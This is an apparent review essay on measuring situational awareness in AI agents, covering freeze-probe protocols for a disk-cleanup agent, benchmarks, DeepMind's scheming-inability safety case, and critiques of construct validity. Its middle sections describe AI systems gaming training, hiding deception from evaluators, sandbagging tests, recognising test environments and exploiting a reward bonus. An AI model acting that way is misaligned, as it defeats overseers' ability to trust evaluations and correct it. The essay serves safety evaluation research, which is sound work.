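The situational part combines four abilities. Two belong to task awareness: inferring causes from a text and planning actions, such as how to stack blocks. The third is recognising misuse. The fourth, stage judgement, means telling whether the model is being evaluated, trained or used. This is self-related awareness, and its test items are adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues report that stage judgement was the only ability of the 13 they compared on which the median model beat people. That is hard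 to reconcile with the median model's even larger lead on social awareness, where it did not beat people on any of the separate abilities. If the result is right, the lead in situational awareness comes from stage judgement, which has nothing to do with the task, and does not show that models have overtaken people at understanding what is going on around them.

The SAW-Bench results date from February 2026, and AwarenessBench appeared in September but tested models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores shouldn't be taken as limits on what today's models can do. A bigger problem for assessing agents is that in all three benchmarks, the model answers questions about a finished text or video. It doesn't choose what it sees, and its answers have no consequences. An agent clearing a server decides which folders to look in, and part of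 its task awareness is knowing which ones it hasn't checked.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

A freeze probe seems well suited to agents because they work in discrete steps, and an assessor can stop them between two commands. Testing an agent differs from testing a pilot in three ways, only one of which clearly makes the assessor's job easier.

An AI agent is easy to copy. At the freeze, the assessor can save the agent's conversation and the state of the server, start as many copies as she likes, and put one question to each. The first question then can't reveal the answer to the second, and the original agent never sees any of them. She can also ask the same question repeatedly. If 17 of 20 copies say that deleting the log will free space and 3 say it won't, the agent's grasp of the matter is shaky, which a single answer would have hidden. To learn how likely the agent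 thinks something is, the assessor should ask for a probability, because 85% of copies could answer "yes" even if every copy were only slightly inclined towards it. The 20 copies give a precise picture of one agent at one moment, so they are not equivalent to 20 participants, and the results at the next freeze may be quite different.

The second difference is that a language model works from a context window, the text it can currently read, which normally includes its instructions and the output of its earlier commands. Blanking the pilot's display leaves her with her memory. Cutting off the agent's access to the server leaves it with a transcript, and if that transcript says the backup folder holds 200 gigabytes, a question about the folder's size tests little more than looking things up. Should the assessor delete the transcript as well? That would test an agent nobody uses, because the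 real one always works with its transcript. It is better to leave the transcript alone and choose questions that it doesn't answer directly. The disk may have been 60% full when the agent last checked, and several minutes of heavy traffic may have passed since. An agent that still answers 60% has read its transcript correctly and lost track of the server. (On long jobs, many agents also replace older text with a summary, so even the transcript may have gaps.)

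SPAM's main measure, response time, transfers to AI agents less well than SAGAT's. A model's response time depends on the hardware and on how much text it writes before answering, so it reveals little about the model's awareness. The assessor could instead record whether the agent has to run a command to find the answer, since a slow response suggests roughly the same thing about a person, that they had to look for it. SART makes even less sense for an agent, because it is unclear what an agent would be rating if it scored its arousal as 5.

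Third, the question can change what the agent does next. Moens and colleagues cite an objection by Sarter and Woods that a freeze may disturb the very awareness it is meant to measure, because the questions cue the participant about what to remember. With an agent, the question stays in the context window word for word. If the assessor asks "Is this the only copy of the customer records?" and then lets the same agent carry on, she has in effect told it to be careful with the backups. Questioning a copy leaves the original unaffected, but a copy that had never considered the backups may work out from the question that they matter, and then reason its way to a correct reply. The assessor would then record awareness that wasn't there until she asked. She can reduce the problem by mixing in questions about unimportant things and by making sure that the alarming answer is often wrong.

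### A freeze-probe protocol for a coding agent

The protocol below illustrates how SAGAT could be adapted to the agent that has to free disk space on a company's server. It is not an established test.

1. Analyse the goals. The engineer wants more free space, no lost data and no downtime. The agent must therefore decide what to delete, what to compress and whether to restart the database. List what each decision requires the agent to know, and write about 60 questions, divided evenly between the three levels.
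2. Run the agent on a replica of the server, with recorded customer traffic. Let it work for a while, then freeze it at random points between commands, at least three times per run.
3. At each freeze, save the conversation and the server. Start copies of the agent that can't run commands, which takes the place of blanking the display.
4. Draw twelve questions, four per level. Put each one to 20 copies, one question per copy, and let the original continue without seeing any of them.
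5. Find the true answers on copies of the server, and score each level separately.

| Level | Example question | How to find the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Does any process have the largest log file open? | List the open files on the saved server |
| Comprehension | Would deleting that file now free any space? | Delete it on a copy and check |
| Projection | How likely is the disk to be over 90% full in 24 hours if nobody intervenes? | Run several copies forward with different traffic |

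The last column shows the main advantage over tests like SA-Bench. The assessor can run the replica forward to see what happens, so she doesn't need annotators to agree on what would probably happen. However, the "true" answers are only as accurate as the replica, so they will be wrong if the real server receives a kind of traffic that nobody recorded.

Two comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret. First, the assessor could put the same questions to a model that has read the instructions but never seen the server, much as Li, Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 without the videos. If that model gets 70% right, most of the agent's score reflects general knowledge of how servers behave. Second, she could restore the commands of some questioned copies, let them continue working, and compare their actions with those of unquestioned copies. If the questioned copies delete fewer folders,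 the questions are acting as warnings.

The protocol would then need the kind of validation that SAGAT has had. For example, the assessor could stop a tool from showing which files are open in half of the runs. Scores on the first two example questions should fall in those runs, while scores on unrelated questions stay about the same. If nothing changes, the questions aren't measuring what the agent has noticed. The assessor could also check whether low scores at a freeze tend to precede bad deletions, though in people the average correlation between awareness scores and performance is only 0.26.

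The engineer could also answer the projection questions at the same freeze, before she sees the agent's answers. That would produce the paired expectations that projection congruence requires. But she can't be copied, so she will remember the questions when she goes back to work.

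## The case for measuring what a model knows about itself

The freeze-probe protocol runs the agent on a replica of the company's server, so its results matter only if the agent would behave the same way on the real one. An agent that recognises the replica might leave the backups alone because it has realised it is being tested, and the engineer would then record caution that she won't see in production. Researchers in AI safety therefore want to measure self-related awareness separately from the agent's understanding of disks and databases.

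### Why self-knowledge could be dangerous

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Magma rewards Alex for whatever its human evaluators approve of. This usually rewards good work, but when the evaluators are wrong, Alex earns the most reward by giving the answer they already believe. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about heliocentrism.

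A model that knows nothing about its training can find such gaps between what people want and what they reward only by accident, but one that understands its evaluators can search for the gaps and predict which tricks the evaluators would catch. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma can penalise every deception it finds, but Ngo and colleagues point out that its staff would then struggle to tell whether the model had improved or had learned which deceptions go unnoticed. Later, when many copies of Alex are working with little supervision, behaving well may stop being the best way for Alex to achieve its goals, and Magma would have had no warning of this from Alex's earlier record.

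Cotra's story explicitly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback is enough to get them there, and that they take only basic precautions. She adopts the first and last assumptions to simplify the discussion and doesn't claim that they are true. *Taken out of context* adds that awareness leads to catastrophe only in a model that also has misaligned goals and is good at long-term planning. This raises the question of why evaluators should measure awareness at all instead of just testing for misaligned goals.

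One reason to measure what a model knows about itself is that questions about its circumstances have right answers. An assessor can check whether an agent knows how much text it can write at a time, but she has no answer key for its goals. The same knowledge would also serve almost any hidden goal. The talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (Cotra, 2023) argues that a model would have a reason to avoid causing trouble while people remain in control, whether it aims at reward, has some simple accidental goal, or has a muddle of goals resembling human desires. If an assessor can show that a model lacks the knowledge to act on any such plan, she doesn't need to find out which goal it has.

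Developers can't easily keep models ignorant about themselves, either. Cotra expects the developers in her scenario to tell their model that it is a machine learning model, because that makes it a better assistant. They also want it to do machine learning research, which requires a detailed understanding of systems like itself. Ngo and colleagues add that a model that knows what it knows can say how confident it is, and one that knows its own abilities can choose a plan it can carry out. They also cite a precedent from before language models, an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

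### How the definition became testable

In 2022 Cotra used "situational awareness" for a loose cluster of skills, including making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped oneself, and knowing one's position relative to others who have power. She placed these skills on a spectrum. A character in a video game has none of them. Laboratory mice may grasp that people control their surroundings, but they don't know what an experiment is. A dog can work out that stealing food when nobody is looking is less likely to get it into trouble. Cotra expected Alex, her hypothetical AI model, to understand its situation better than a college student understands how a professor's politics affect grading.

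GPT-3 ranked low on situational awareness. It had some facts about itself but made little use of them. With the right prompt, it would say that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it couldn't consistently predict the text of a description of its own design and training.

Ngo and colleagues therefore included the use of knowledge in their definition, which makes it testable. In their account, a highly aware model can use facts such as which algorithms and data people probably used to train it, which interface it is working through, and how people might deploy other copies of it. When they gave an early version of GPT-4 an existing set of difficult questions about models' architecture and training, it answered 85% correctly. They also describe a case in which a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address, and it invented code that called a large language model much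 like itself. Neither example shows that a model uses such knowledge unprompted, but both suggest that the models had it.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al.) sets three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human engineer does. It must be able to tell which of these stages it is in, provided the stages differ enough to tell apart. Its knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning the model knows the facts are about itself.

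They explain self-locating knowledge with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story.

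A language model can be in the same position. Suppose its training text included an article about a safety test in which coding agents have to free disk space on a fake server. The model could summarise the article perfectly and still not connect "coding agents" with itself, or the fake server with the one it is working on. The article would then not affect what the model does with the backups. Berglund and colleagues judged in 2023 that models at the level of GPT-3, before any training as assistants, could not recognise their stage of development or tell which of the things they knew applied to them.

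Laine and colleagues, who published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, require a model to know less about engineering and to act more on what it knows. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, draws on their work and several related papers to define a model as situationally aware if it knows its identity and other facts about itself, can make inferences about its situation, and acts on this knowledge. This definition suits testing better because it allows for degrees. An agent can know its own output limit without knowing how it was trained, and act sensibly on what it does know.

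### Acting on facts that the prompt leaves out

Berglund and colleagues tested out-of-context reasoning, the ability to recall a fact from training and use it when it isn't in the prompt. This ability probably has to come before situational awareness, which they thought was still very weak and didn't test directly.

Researchers invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on descriptions of the chatbots that included no examples of their answers. In the test, GPT-3 was given a chatbot's name and a question, and had to answer as that chatbot would. For Pangolin, it had to reply in German to an English question, without writing out any reasoning first.

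GPT-3 failed at first. After training on 300 copies of each description, it answered at most 6% of the questions correctly, compared with 2% before training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. It rose further in larger models when the training also included worked examples from other chatbots. When the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, so that the model had to combine facts from two documents, the best model scored 9%.

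It is unclear why paraphrases helped, but Berglund and colleagues noticed that after training on a sentence of the form "X was the mayor of this town", a model could not supply X when the sentence started with the town. The way a fact is phrased in training seems to affect whether a model can use it later.

A score of 17% is low, but a model that ignored the descriptions would have been unlikely to reply in German at all. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, and the larger ones were better at acting on them. GPT-3 could also distinguish accurate information about chatbots from inaccurate information. When two invented news sources disagreed about the chatbots and one of them was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 followed that source in 92% of new cases. A model learning about itself from the internet would need a similar ability, since much of what people write about AI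 systems is wrong or out of date.

Another experiment gave the model something to gain. Berglund and colleagues took a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, and trained it by trial and error to write film reviews, with the reward

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y).$$

Here $y$ is the review, the first term scores how positive the review is from 0 to 1, and the second adds 10 points if the review is in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin soon began earning the bonus. After 500 steps, they wrote in German 88% of the time, and their average reward was 9.16. Models trained only on descriptions of the other chatbots never earned it, and their reward levelled off at about 0.95.

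This is the paper's clearest demonstration of why self-related knowledge worries people. Trial and error had not revealed a flaw in the reward, but the model could easily exploit it after reading a relevant fact elsewhere. Developers publish papers about their safety tests, and those papers can end up in later models' training text.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, though, that these are toy experiments. Even a score close to 100% on the chatbot tests would not show that a model was dangerously aware. The prompt also specifies which chatbot the model should be, or at least which company's, so the model never has to work out its own identity.

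### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues ask models about their real selves. Their dataset has more than 13,000 questions and instructions in seven categories, which cover all three parts of their definition of situational awareness.

| Part of the definition | A task in the dataset | What the disk-space agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Predict its own behaviour | Say correctly that it won't remember this job next week |
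| Inference about its situation | Tell an evaluation from real use | Conclude from the file dates that the server is a replica |
| Action | Follow an instruction that depends on which model it is | Split a long report into parts because it knows its output limit |

The best model tested scored 54%, compared with 27.4% for guessing and 90.7% for the upper baseline, which put it about 42% of the way from guessing to the baseline. *AI Awareness* somewhat overstates the performance of models of that generation when it describes them as increasingly close to expert humans on such tests.

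Laine and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were built from. The chat models did better on the dataset but no better on tests of general knowledge. This is good evidence that self-related awareness is partly separate from general knowledge, because the extra training taught the models something about being an assistant without teaching them much else. The result also fits Cotra's prediction that developers will teach models about themselves to make them useful.

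The 2024 scores are now out of date. AwarenessBench adapted its stage-judgement questions from this dataset, and those were the questions on which the median model beat people. These questions also matter most to anyone relying on a test.

### What follows when a model fails

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that a safety case should argue convincingly from evidence that the risk of harm is within an acceptable bound. Phuong and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, based theirs on what a model can't do. They argue that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model must understand its own deployment well enough to find an opportunity, then take it without getting caught. If so, a model that lacks this understanding can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are.

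Phuong and colleagues wrote eleven tests of situational awareness, which give the model a job and leave it to discover something about itself. In "Max Tokens", the agent has to write a text longer than its configuration file lets it write at once. It can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits the file. In "Faulty Tool", the agent has to solve problems with a calculator that gives wrong answers. The suite also includes tests of stealth, the ability to pursue an objective without alerting the model's overseers.

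Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges. It did notably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two challenges, "read logs" and "approved directories", but showed no consistent improvement overall.

Google needed the argument almost immediately. External testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google agreed that users might occasionally run into this, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Evidence about the model's inclinations had come back bad, and the capability tests still gave a reason for reassurance. It is hard to think of a better advertisement for measuring awareness separately. (Google called this whole approach to misalignment exploratory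 and did not attach formal criteria for accepting risk to the scores.)

The argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. These are that scheming requires the kind of awareness the tests measure, that the tests are no harder than the opportunities to scheme a model would meet in real use, and that the model is trying to pass. One of Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at Faulty Tool shows how the last premise can fail without any intent to deceive. The model considered that the calculator might be broken and wondered whether to fix it, but then reasoned that a strange tool in a setting like this is usually there for a purpose, and leaned towards using it as it was. If the test rewards working around the fault, a model that reasons this way can fail even though it understood the situation.

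A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google looked for this with automated checks and by reading transcripts. It found cases where Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in a synthetic environment, but none where it deliberately underperformed. Deliberately failing a test of situational awareness also requires some situational awareness, so a model that is far from passing probably can't do it. The concern grows as models get closer to passing.

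Failing a test of situational awareness is weaker evidence that a model lacks it if the model might have failed on purpose. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has the situational awareness it would need to scheme. Suppose also that models without this awareness fail the tests 95% of the time, while models that have it and try to pass fail 10% of the time. If the new model fails, the assessor should lower her estimate to about 4%. But if one in three aware models would fail deliberately, she should lower it only to about 15%.

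### What follows when a model passes

Even if an agent needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, having it doesn't mean the agent will cause harm or is even inclined to. An agent that knows it will forget this job by next week can leave the engineer a note about the backups. One that knows it is on the live server has good reason to be more careful. A high score is therefore not evidence about the agent's aims, but it makes the engineer's other evidence harder to interpret.

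In her 2023 talk, Cotra illustrates the difficulty with results that a developer might one day see. Suppose the developer trains models not to tell users what they want to hear, using examples that experts have carefully prepared. A model with 10 billion parameters needs tens of thousands of these examples to behave well, one with 100 billion needs a thousand, and one with 10 trillion needs about three. The developer could not tell from these results whether large models are naturally inclined to be honest or are just quick to work out what their trainers are looking for. In the second case, they might drop the honest behaviour equally quickly if they thought that nobody could correct them.

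Cotra's next example is a coding model that could slip bugs into its work. The developer penalises the bugs a hurried reviewer can find, then has an expert check whether the model has also stopped inserting subtler ones. If it has, it may have learned to write honest code, or it may know enough about how developers evaluate models to expect the expert's check. Cotra still thinks developers should make such measurements, as long as they interpret them with care.

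The same problem affects the disk-space test. Suppose that an aligned agent leaves the only backup alone in 99% of runs on the replica. A misaligned agent that takes the replica for an unwatched live server leaves it alone in 40%. If the engineer runs the test once and the backup survives, the odds that her agent is aligned go up by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{backup survives} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{backup survives} \mid \text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.99}{0.40} \approx 2.5.$$

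Now suppose that the misaligned agent recognises the replica and behaves well, so that the backup survives in 99% of its runs too. The factor falls to 1, and the engineer learns nothing about the agent's alignment. This calculation assumes that the agent is misaligned and hides it, which she can't determine from its awareness score. But she can use the score to judge whether she has to take that possibility seriously.

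Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction between low and high capability. It defines a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without additional safeguards. If a model is below all of the framework's capability levels, Google considers the risk of deploying it acceptable, because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to cause serious harm. Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, Google must periodically reassess the risk from misalignment. Before releasing the model, it must judge either that safeguards such as monitoring have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities.

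Google's newer models are getting close to that point. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the safety report for that 2026 model, in which Google says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the level. Gemini 4 Argon may not pass all eleven tests, but Google can't argue that it is incapable, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, and has to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the model's propensities. Much of that evidence comes from the model's behavior in tests, and thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being tested, with mixed evidence on how far this affects the results.

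## The case against situational awareness as a measurable quantity

Anyone who scores an agent's situational awareness assumes that the agent has a certain amount of it. Critics in human factors research have disputed this assumption about people since the 1990s, and critics of AI safety research now raise similar doubts about language models. If they are right, assessors who use awareness as evidence about alignment may have no single quantity to measure.

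### Awareness as its own explanation

Suppose an administrator deletes the only copy of a company's customer records. An investigator concludes that she did it because she had lost situational awareness. When her manager asks how he knows, the investigator points to the deleted records, so his conclusion restates the accident without explaining it.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned human factors researchers about using situation awareness in circular explanations. He thought the concept was useful as a description because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters in a task. He objected to treating awareness as an object inside a person's head that causes good or bad performance, since it then becomes "the cause of itself".

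Dekker (2015) writes in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that the warning had little effect. Researchers kept counting loss of awareness as a cause of incidents, and investigators and courts began to accuse pilots and other practitioners of losing it. Dekker argues that this accusation means only that we now know more about the situation than the people involved apparently did at the time. An investigator who already knows what was in the backup folder may struggle to see why deleting it looked reasonable.

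A freeze probe avoids the circularity because it measures awareness before anything goes wrong and scores the answers against the simulator's actual state. A pilot can fail the questions and still fly well, and this evidently happens, because awareness scores correlate only weakly with performance. If researchers were inferring awareness from performance, the correlation would be close to 1.

Under that defence, the score is so loosely connected to performance that it is a poor explanation for any particular accident. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that awareness caused good performance, since experienced people may both know more and perform better. Flach's objection therefore holds against the investigator's report, though not against SAGAT scores.

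### New labels for old problems

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized folk models more broadly. Their main example was complacency, the idea that people who rely on automation stop checking it. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into specific things researchers can measure. They also argued that such models are hard to falsify and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study characteristics of performance and rely less on inferred states of mind.

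Defenders of situational awareness replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concept, along with the related concepts of mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that situational awareness is distinct from attention, memory, workload and the decisions people make with what they know.

SAGAT's questions cover specific things that an operator needs to know, so the charge of relabelling doesn't fit them well. It applies better to the total score, which doesn't show which questions the operator got wrong.

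The defenders only partly answer the objection about falsification. Experiments on awareness can fail to find a predicted effect, and some do. But *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* found that Endsley's review counted only significant results, a practice that hides many of the failures.

It is also hard to show that awareness and workload are distinct. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. Busy people probably have less attention to spare for their surroundings, but awareness scores would also fall if the questions partly measured workload, with busier people scoring lower. More convincing evidence would come from changing one while holding the other constant, for instance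 with a display that helps operators understand the task without making them less busy.

The complaint about overuse is the most troubling one for AI. Endsley's concept came from research on people controlling machines. Researchers now use the same name for a language model's knowledge of its own architecture, but decades of experiments on pilots can't justify extending the concept this way.

### Whose awareness counts

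Flach also doubted that awareness belongs to one person. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, he argued that cognition is spread over people and their surroundings. He compared this with populations of foxes and rabbits. Neither population determines the other, so a biologist has to study them together. Stanton's later model of distributed situation awareness, which *Just aware enough* cites, treats awareness as a collaborative process between agents. On this view, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, so one member's score means little.

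Suppose neither the engineer nor her disk-space agent knows that a folder holds the only backup, but a monitoring tool blocks any command that would delete it. The records are safe, even though both would fail a question about the folder. Now suppose instead that both know about the folder and would answer correctly. The records are in danger if each assumes that the other has made a second copy.

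Endsley rejects the claim that her model puts awareness strictly inside the head. Her definition of team awareness is also a partial reply, because it depends on whether each member knows what their own responsibilities require. If the agent has sole authority to delete folders, what it knows matters, whatever other tools are running. A score for one member can therefore be meaningful, but it doesn't show that the whole arrangement is safe.

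At the same conference, the physician Charles Billings told his colleagues that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", but he went on to list what they could measure, including an operator's knowledge of the relevant features of a situation. He also used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could know from the available information, and actual awareness is what the operator knows.

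The distinction is useful for testing agents. If no file or message records that the backup is the only copy, the agent's ignorance is the company's fault, and a better model may not do any better. If a note in the folder records this and the agent never opened it, the agent missed something it could have known. A test that scores answers only against the true state of the server would treat the two cases alike.

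### Anecdotes, controls and the language of minds

In the 1970s, several researchers believed that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

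*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) finds similar faults in research on AI scheming. It accepts that scheming is possible and worth studying, but argues that many researchers rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, work without a clear theory, and describe models in mental terms that the results don't support.

Needham and colleagues showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can identify when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show self-related awareness, because sorting transcripts is a different ability from knowing one's own circumstances. Similarly, an image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

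This objection seems right, but it leaves open whether the models can also tell when they are being tested themselves. Being able to spot a test in a transcript is part of what that requires. Whether a model applies this ability to its own situation has to be tested separately, since an amnesiac Brad Pitt could read about Brad Pitt without realizing that he is reading about himself.

Missing controls are easier to fix. Suppose the disk-space agent writes "this may be a test" in 4% of its runs on the replica. The assessor also needs to know how often it writes this on live servers. If the rate there is also 4%, the remark gives her no reason to think that the agent can tell the replica from a live server.

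*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports a control of this kind on open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the ordinary transcript test, 24 of 37 models beat chance. The best scored 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts where format and purpose varied independently, so that some genuine requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. One version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it had been recognising what benchmark questions look like. Larger models may well do better, but a test without this control can't show it.

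The circularity Flach described can also appear in research on AI. *AI Awareness* defines awareness as a functional capacity and reports that more aware agents tend to behave more intelligently. But researchers detect a functional capacity through successful behaviour. If they measure awareness and intelligence with different planning tests, a correlation between the scores may show only that models that do well on one planning test do well on another. The survey also lists problems with current tests, including sensitivity to prompt wording and the presence of test questions in training data, either of which could change a score without any change in awareness.

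These weaknesses are common in AI evaluation. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers precisely define what they want to measure, measure its components separately, and check whether a model fails for an unrelated reason, such as trouble with the answer format.

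### Whether the tests agree with one another

Scores on tests of the same trait should correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). If scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than they predict scores on history trivia, the two benchmarks may measure only general test performance.

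The tests of situational awareness ask about very different things.

| Test | What a model needs to do |
|---|---|
| SA-Bench | Match ships to missions and forecast news events |
| SAW-Bench | Work out where a person with a camera is and how she got there |
| AwarenessBench (situational part) | Infer causes, plan actions, recognise misuse, and tell evaluation from training and use |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | Know facts about itself and act on them |
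| Google's eleven challenges | Discover features of its own setup while doing a job |

Nobody appears to have published the correlations between these tests across a shared set of models. They would be simple to calculate, but AwarenessBench and the Situational Awareness Dataset would correlate partly because some of their questions overlap.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a theory should predict which correlations to expect. Endsley's theory predicts that a model which misses the facts about a server will also tend to misjudge what they mean. No comparable theory predicts that a model which knows its own output limit will also be good at retracing a walk through a car park. If those two scores were unrelated, each test could still be valid, but there would be no reason to average them into one score for situational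 awareness.

Evaluation awareness is only one component of self-related awareness, yet even it seems to consist of several loosely connected abilities. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of it and found a significant correlation in only 1 of 15 pairs.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks covering eleven concepts, which did not include situational awareness. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, while benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge were hard to tell apart. How a benchmark was scored, for example by multiple choice or by another language model, predicted its similarity to other benchmarks about twice as strongly as the concept it was supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't necessarily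 mean that any of them is badly built, since the concept may have several parts.

It is also unclear how much awareness scores add to a measure of general capability. The best evidence that they add something is still that chat models beat their base models on the Situational Awareness Dataset but not on tests of general knowledge. Li and colleagues report that AwarenessBench scores correlate imperfectly with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and with GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. They take this as a sign that their benchmark complements these two measures.

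Imperfect correlation alone can't establish that, because random error weakens any correlation. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of two tests, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

Suppose two tests with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 measure exactly the same ability, so their true correlation is 1. Their observed correlation would be about 0.73. Noise alone would explain the difference, but someone could mistake it for evidence of a separate ability.

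The results of AwarenessBench also give a reason to doubt its total score. Models with higher totals tend to score lower on two of the component abilities, monitoring their own thinking and forming a stable self-image. A developer who looked only at the total would think the model was becoming more aware in general.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* shows how much an assessment of situational awareness can depend on the raters' judgement. Three raters examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged situational awareness "weakly implausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". No other property's rating was as sensitive to scoring.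 The evidence covers models available up to mid-2025, so the rating may not hold for current ones.

### Profiles in place of a score

Meertens, Lee and Deroy accept much of this criticism in *Just aware enough* but still think that researchers can evaluate awareness. They would give each system a profile of separate abilities, and they set four requirements for the evaluation. It must suit the system's domain and cover several dimensions. It must work at any scale, from one robot to a swarm, without assuming in advance which unit is the right one. Finally, it must predict performance on particular tasks while describing abilities general enough to compare across systems.

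An ability, on this account, means reliable success under varied conditions. An agent could notice once by luck that a folder is irreplaceable, so the evaluator needs a set of tasks that show how consistent the ability is, whether it survives disruption, and whether it extends to new conditions.

They suggest five provisional dimensions, mainly with robots in mind. The right-hand column applies these to the disk-space agent.

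| Dimension | An ability the agent might need |
|---|---|
| Spatial | Track which folders are on which disk |
| Temporal | Recognise that an hour-old listing may be out of date |
| Self-awareness | Detect that one of its tools is broken |
| Metacognitive | Judge when it knows too little to delete a folder |
| Agentive | Tell which of its commands it can undo |

The proposal's version of self-awareness covers only a system's physical condition, such as faults and damage. A system's ability to recognise that it is being tested would need a separate dimension, which the proposal allows because different systems may need different dimensions.

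An experiment with a robot swarm illustrates the advantage of profiles over a single awareness score. The experiment varied how precisely the robots knew where boxes were and whether they could only detect a fault or also diagnose it. The swarm with the most information of both kinds would presumably have received the highest score, but it was not the most efficient.

Profiles avoid the problem of relabelling because they break awareness into specific abilities. They also let an evaluator treat the engineer, the agent and the monitoring tool as one system. Circularity is harder to avoid. An evaluator who infers an ability from success on certain tasks learns nothing by using that ability to explain the success, so the profile has to predict results on tasks outside the original set. Meertens, Lee and Deroy leave the choice of tasks and metrics open, which suits a field with so many kinds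 of system but also lets a developer choose tasks after seeing which ones its agent can do.

### What alignment assessors would give up

Without a single score, an assessor could not say that an agent falls below the level of awareness it needs to scheme. The assessor could still make a narrower version of Google DeepMind's argument from inability by naming particular abilities that scheming requires, such as discovering which logs the overseers read, and showing that the agent lacks at least one of them. This is probably an improvement, because people can dispute the importance of a named ability more easily than the meaning of a total score. But the argument fails if the agent can scheme without the missing ability.

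Assessors would also have to test an agent separately for each job. An agent that keeps track of files on a server may lose track of appointments in a calendar, so a company that uses it for both would need two profiles, and new ones when the model changes.

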